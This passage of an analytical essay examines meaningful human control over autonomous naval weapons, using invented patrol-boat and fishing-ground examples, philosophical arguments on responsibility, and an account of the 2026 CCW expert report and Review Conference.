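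The TAO has time to find this out. Suppose the drone needs 40 seconds to turn its camera back, which leaves him 50 to look and decide. But he will ask for the camera only if he knows about the gap, and the display shows a single unbroken track. The commander's reasons include sparing fishermen, but the software responds only to size and speed, so the system fails the tracking condition until somebody looks at the boat.

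Tracing may fail as well. The TAO understands the missile, but nobody has told him that the software joins sightings across gaps. The engineer who wrote that rule did not expect the navy to use it in a fishing ground. The commander who approved the software for these waters may have known about both the rule and the fishing ground, if he read the test results. If he did not, a person approved the shot without anyone understanding the risk.

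Whether the drone's crew can stop an attack after launch depends on how the missile is guided. If they saw nets on the target's deck, they could still divert a laser-guided missile, but not one that used its own radar.

The navy could repair most of this without adding anyone to the watch. The display could mark the gap, the software could withhold its recommendation until a camera has confirmed the boat, and the tactical action officer could train on cases with broken tracks. Pointing to such repairs is the theory's main practical advantage over requiring a "human in the loop", which the faulty arrangement already had.

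The theory is difficult to turn into a rule for two reasons. First, it doesn't specify whose reasons count when a fleet commander wants the boat sunk quickly and the TAO wants another look. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ranked reasons by how close they are to the action, from an operator's immediate intention to distant plans and social norms. This ranking helps describe such a conflict, but someone still has to decide whose reasons prevail. Second, the theory sets no threshold. Software that mistakes one trawler in 100 for a warship responds to the right reasons most of the time, but a test plan needs to specify whether that is often enough.

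It also allows a machine to act for a long time without supervision, provided that the machine tracks the right reasons and somebody understood it beforehand. This seems acceptable for a close-in gun that fires at fast missiles for a few minutes, but less so for a vessel that hunts ships for a week, because the person who understood the vessel at launch may know little about the waters it has reached days later.

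### Arguments for a binding standard

Treaty supporters start with two of a commander's legal duties: to attack only military targets (distinction) and to avoid excessive civilian harm (proportionality). Software can help with distinction, since a warship's hull and radar emissions often differ from a merchant ship's. Proportionality is harder to automate because the value of sinking a boat depends on the campaign. That value may be high while the boat is laying mines ahead of a convoy and close to nothing once it has finished and is heading home.

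A person therefore has to judge proportionality, but can do so before launch if limits on time and area keep the assumptions behind that judgment true. The legal argument supports such limits more strongly than it supports human approval of every shot. It does not prove that states need new law, because these duties already exist. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were among those that considered existing law sufficient, while other governments saw a gap because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines.

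Austria gave a more practical reason at a meeting in September 2026. Its delegate warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This matters at sea because navies share the same waters, and a neutral merchant captain cannot know which manoeuvres each navy's software classifies as hostile.

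Predictability is different from reliability. A weapon that is right 99 times in 100 is still unpredictable if nobody knows what causes the one error. A weapon that fails more often, but only in heavy rain, may be safer because a commander can avoid using it then. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) links predictability to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, arguing that an attacker must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

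People are unpredictable too, but one lookout's mistake usually affects only one ship, while identical software on 50 vessels can make the same mistake on all of them when the same unfamiliar conditions arise.

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 is a naval precedent for a binding rule of this kind. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and it requires torpedoes to become harmless once they miss. These rules on loss of control are specific enough for an engineer to implement and test. A rule on what a crewless vessel does after losing its link could be just as specific.

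Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human should deliberate before anyone is killed, because a machine cannot grasp what it means to take a life. This argument from dignity does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots also warned of a threat to human dignity.

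The argument from dignity has less force when the target is a warship. An officer who fires an ordinary missile at a frigate does not deliberate about each sailor, and may not know how many are aboard. He does decide that the attack justifies killing them, which software cannot do, but he could make the same decision when sending a crewless vessel to find that frigate. The argument is stronger when the weapon's sensors pick out people, as with a gun that fires at anyone who climbs aboard a crewless vessel.

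### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because nobody can fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007 by considering three candidates for blame. The programmers could not foresee everything the weapon would learn, and may have warned its users of this. The commander who sent it did not choose the target it hit. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death.

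A commander can answer for sending out a vessel that misidentifies one trawler in 100, even though he did not choose the trawler, if testers had measured that error rate, someone had told him about it and he was free to refuse. In that case he took a known risk. Without those conditions, he is answering for something he could neither foresee nor avoid. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argues that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of such control.

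The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified the opposite danger, that the wrong person takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the Air France airliner. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer was arguably also blaming the nearest operator.

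In the example with the patrol boat, the log would show that the TAO approved a missile that hit a trawler, but it might not show that the display had hidden the gap in the track. A rule that only requires a person to approve every shot could therefore identify someone to blame for every mistake without giving anyone more control. Elish's argument is a good reason to impose duties on designers and on the officials who approve a weapon, though it doesn't excuse an officer who had time to consider the evidence and ignored it. Negotiators removed references to design and development from the text they adopted in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

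### Control before the operator, and control by machines

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose targets, argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the operator and the weapon. Planners, analysts, lawyers and commanders do much of the targeting work before anyone launches. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, but other people may have studied it for weeks. The boat attack on a fixed installation at Bandar Abbas fits her account.

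Her argument works best for stationary targets. In the patrol boat example, the planners had approved an attack on a particular boat, and their care did not help once the software switched to a different one. Against a moving target, the person with the newest information has to be able to act on it. Spreading control over many people can also lead each of them to rely on someone else's check.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than people. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfillment" as well, which was the Navy specialists' explanation for the false reports aboard the *Vincennes*. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances,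 but it does not claim that autonomous weapons already do so.

Arkin's point about self-protection applies well to crewless vessels. A navy can let an empty boat take a hit rather than fire on an unidentified contact, but it could hardly do the same with a destroyer carrying 300 people. Navies may not choose this restraint, however. The Pentagon's 2023 directive made it easier to defend crewless vessels with automatic weapons. Testing the wider claim that machines make fewer errors would require a trial in which crews and software judge the same contacts using the same faulty sensors, and no navy has published one.

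A rule requiring approval for each shot could also lose a ship. Suppose 12 of the slower missiles from the earlier time budget cross the horizon together. The TAO has 27 seconds to act and needs 5 for each approval, so he approves five shots and the other seven missiles continue unopposed. This is a decisive objection to individual approval in close defence, but a much weaker one to meaningful human control, because a captain could decide on the whole raid at once by activating a narrow rule. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, and 12 missiles arriving together could reasonably count as one attack.

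The objection is also weaker for a crewless vessel. Losing the vessel may do less harm than sinking a passing ferry, so its owner can accept a rule that sometimes leaves the vessel undefended.

### Merchant ships, fishing boats and neutrals

The open ocean has fewer civilians than a city, which is why some defenders of naval autonomy argue that it is safer at sea. But navies often fight in straits, near ports and along coasts, where merchant ships and fishing boats gather.

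In another invented example, a crewless vessel sails at 20 knots and watches a strip of sea 10 kilometres wide, so it covers about 370 square kilometres an hour. In a fishing ground with one boat per 10 square kilometres, it meets about 37 boats an hour. If its software mistakes 1 in 100 boats for a target, it has a 31% chance of making at least one mistake in the first hour and would make about nine in a day. In open ocean with one boat per 1,000 square kilometres, the same software would make one mistake about every 11 days. Limiting where the vessel operates can therefore protect more people than a modest improvement in accuracy.

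Ships' broadcasts are of limited help in identifying vessels. Larger merchant ships must carry a transmitter that reports their identity and position, but many small boats carry none. In 2024, Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with these broadcasts and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Software that flagged vessels as suspicious for not broadcasting would therefore flag most of these fishing vessels.

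People also mistake civilian vessels for warships. In 1904 a Russian fleet in the North Sea, thousands of miles from Japan, took British trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats. The Russians killed fishermen and hit one of their own cruisers. The incident is a reason not to assume that human control is enough by itself, though it does not suggest that software would recognise trawlers easily.

Correctly identifying a neutral ship does not settle whether a warship may attack it. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, allows an attack on a neutral merchant ship that runs a blockade if the ship intentionally and clearly refuses to stop after a warning. Someone has to give the warning, listen to the reply and decide whether the captain is refusing or has engine trouble. An unmanned vessel with no link to its operators is poorly suited to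 these tasks.

An enemy warship is not always a lawful target. Its crew may surrender or abandon ship, and the law protects sailors in the water. A weapon that recognises only the shape of the hull would keep attacking in either case.

### Whether air defence has already lowered the standard

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 report on air defence, international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that states have already been setting a standard for human control without debating it. They trace how software took over more of the work of finding, identifying and prioritising targets, often leaving the operator with a few seconds to approve or veto an engagement and a limited understanding of how the system had reached its result. As more states used such weapons, they argue, this reduced role came to look normal and acceptable. Their evidence includes the *Vincennes*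 and Patriot shootdowns.

Accidents are an uncertain basis for this conclusion. They show how control can fail, but not how often the same arrangement worked or what would have happened without it. A ship that had relied on slower human decisions might have lost its crew. The *Vincennes* is also a doubtful example, because a captain made the decision and the ship's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude. A practice also does not become law just because it is common, and governments are free to adopt a higher standard than their navies now meet.

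Their broader point about how standards shift is more convincing. The Pentagon's exemptions from senior review, for example, first covered defense against urgent attacks on crewed ships and installations. In 2023, the Pentagon extended them to less urgent cases on crewless vessels. If a treaty let each government define control for itself, navies could treat such arrangements as sufficient.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

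The CCW's parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group a new mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed the experts to draft the substance of a treaty before agreeing on whether to adopt one.

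They officially adopted their report on 4 September 2026, although the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the agreement a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition a mixed success.

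Before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode probably meets the definition because, although it was built to stop missiles, it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft. That would not make the gun illegal, since the report prohibits only weapons that cannot comply with the law.

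He also distinguished a group of targets from a category. If an officer picks out a particular formation of boats, the officer has chosen the targets. If the officer gives the system a class of boats and it chooses among them, the weapon is autonomous, even though the officer set the class. This is close to the American distinction between a specific flotilla and a type of ship. A crew could not keep a weapon from counting as autonomous by writing a detailed doctrine statement.

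The word "combination" could cause trouble for networked fleets. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text only requires them to be "operating together". The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. *EJIL: Talk!* disagrees, because a network may use a different sensor, computer and weapon for each engagement. In a carrier strike group, a drone might find a boat, a destroyer's software identify it and a crewless vessel fire. Lawyers could then have to review sensors that were not bought as part of a weapon. That would be a burden, but the review would also cover the identification software that shapes the TAO's decision.

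The draft had been fairly detailed on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts on 1 September, lists its main parts: a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements; assurance that only a human could change the mission's parameters; and the ability to deactivate the weapon. These cover much of what the patrol boat example required, especially the power to stop.

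The final version kept the requirement for human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch reports that it dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. France later said the text also lacked limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a vessel given a lawful order to attack one flotilla could widen its own search when the flotilla escaped.

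Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It is sensible not to require constant control, since that would outlaw many homing missiles. But if the phrase creates no new legal standard, it is unclear whether it would change anything a navy does.

### What the parties want

The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two rules that go beyond existing law. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, military radars and warships. At sea, it would permit an automatic gun to fire at a missile, and might permit a crewless vessel to hunt frigates if its users could limit the effects. It would rule out autonomous attacks on a fishing boat that was carrying weapons, because the boat might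 have unloaded them by the time the missile arrived.

The restriction would protect most of the vessels that software is likely to confuse, but an enemy could exploit it by using converted trawlers. A navy could still attack the trawlers if a person selected each one. The two rules would also conflict with the American exemption for crewless vessels. Under the rules, a supervised automatic gun defending a crewless vessel could not fire at a civilian motorboat whose crew was trying to seize that vessel.

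Russia's delegate told the September meeting that Russia sees no convincing reason for additional restrictions. Russia argues that international law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form. That would make "meaningful human control" nearly useless as a common standard, because a government could describe almost any arrangement as its chosen form of control.

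The United States praised the agreed definition and the passages on human judgment. It asked for more time and for further work on how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. It also proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice. These could help navies compare how they test an operator's decisions, but outsiders would depend on what each government chose to disclose.

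Supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiation. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states holding that view, including 70 of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority.

### The November Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. That support was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and one objection can block a decision.

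*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and relies partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By 3.30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. Løvold reports that Russia objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying the *Guardian*, also reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

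According to Anews, the parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about applying the law of war to autonomous weapons, and the group will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but any state that opposes binding rules can use the same veto in 2028.

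Supporters could go to the UN General Assembly instead. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The Assembly can adopt a text by majority, so no single government could block it. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which other states negotiated outside the CCW. If the United States stayed out of this treaty too, an American sailor supervising crewless vessels would still work under the Pentagon's directive. The treaty might affect the sailor's ship only when it sailed with an ally that had joined and could not take part in certain attacks.
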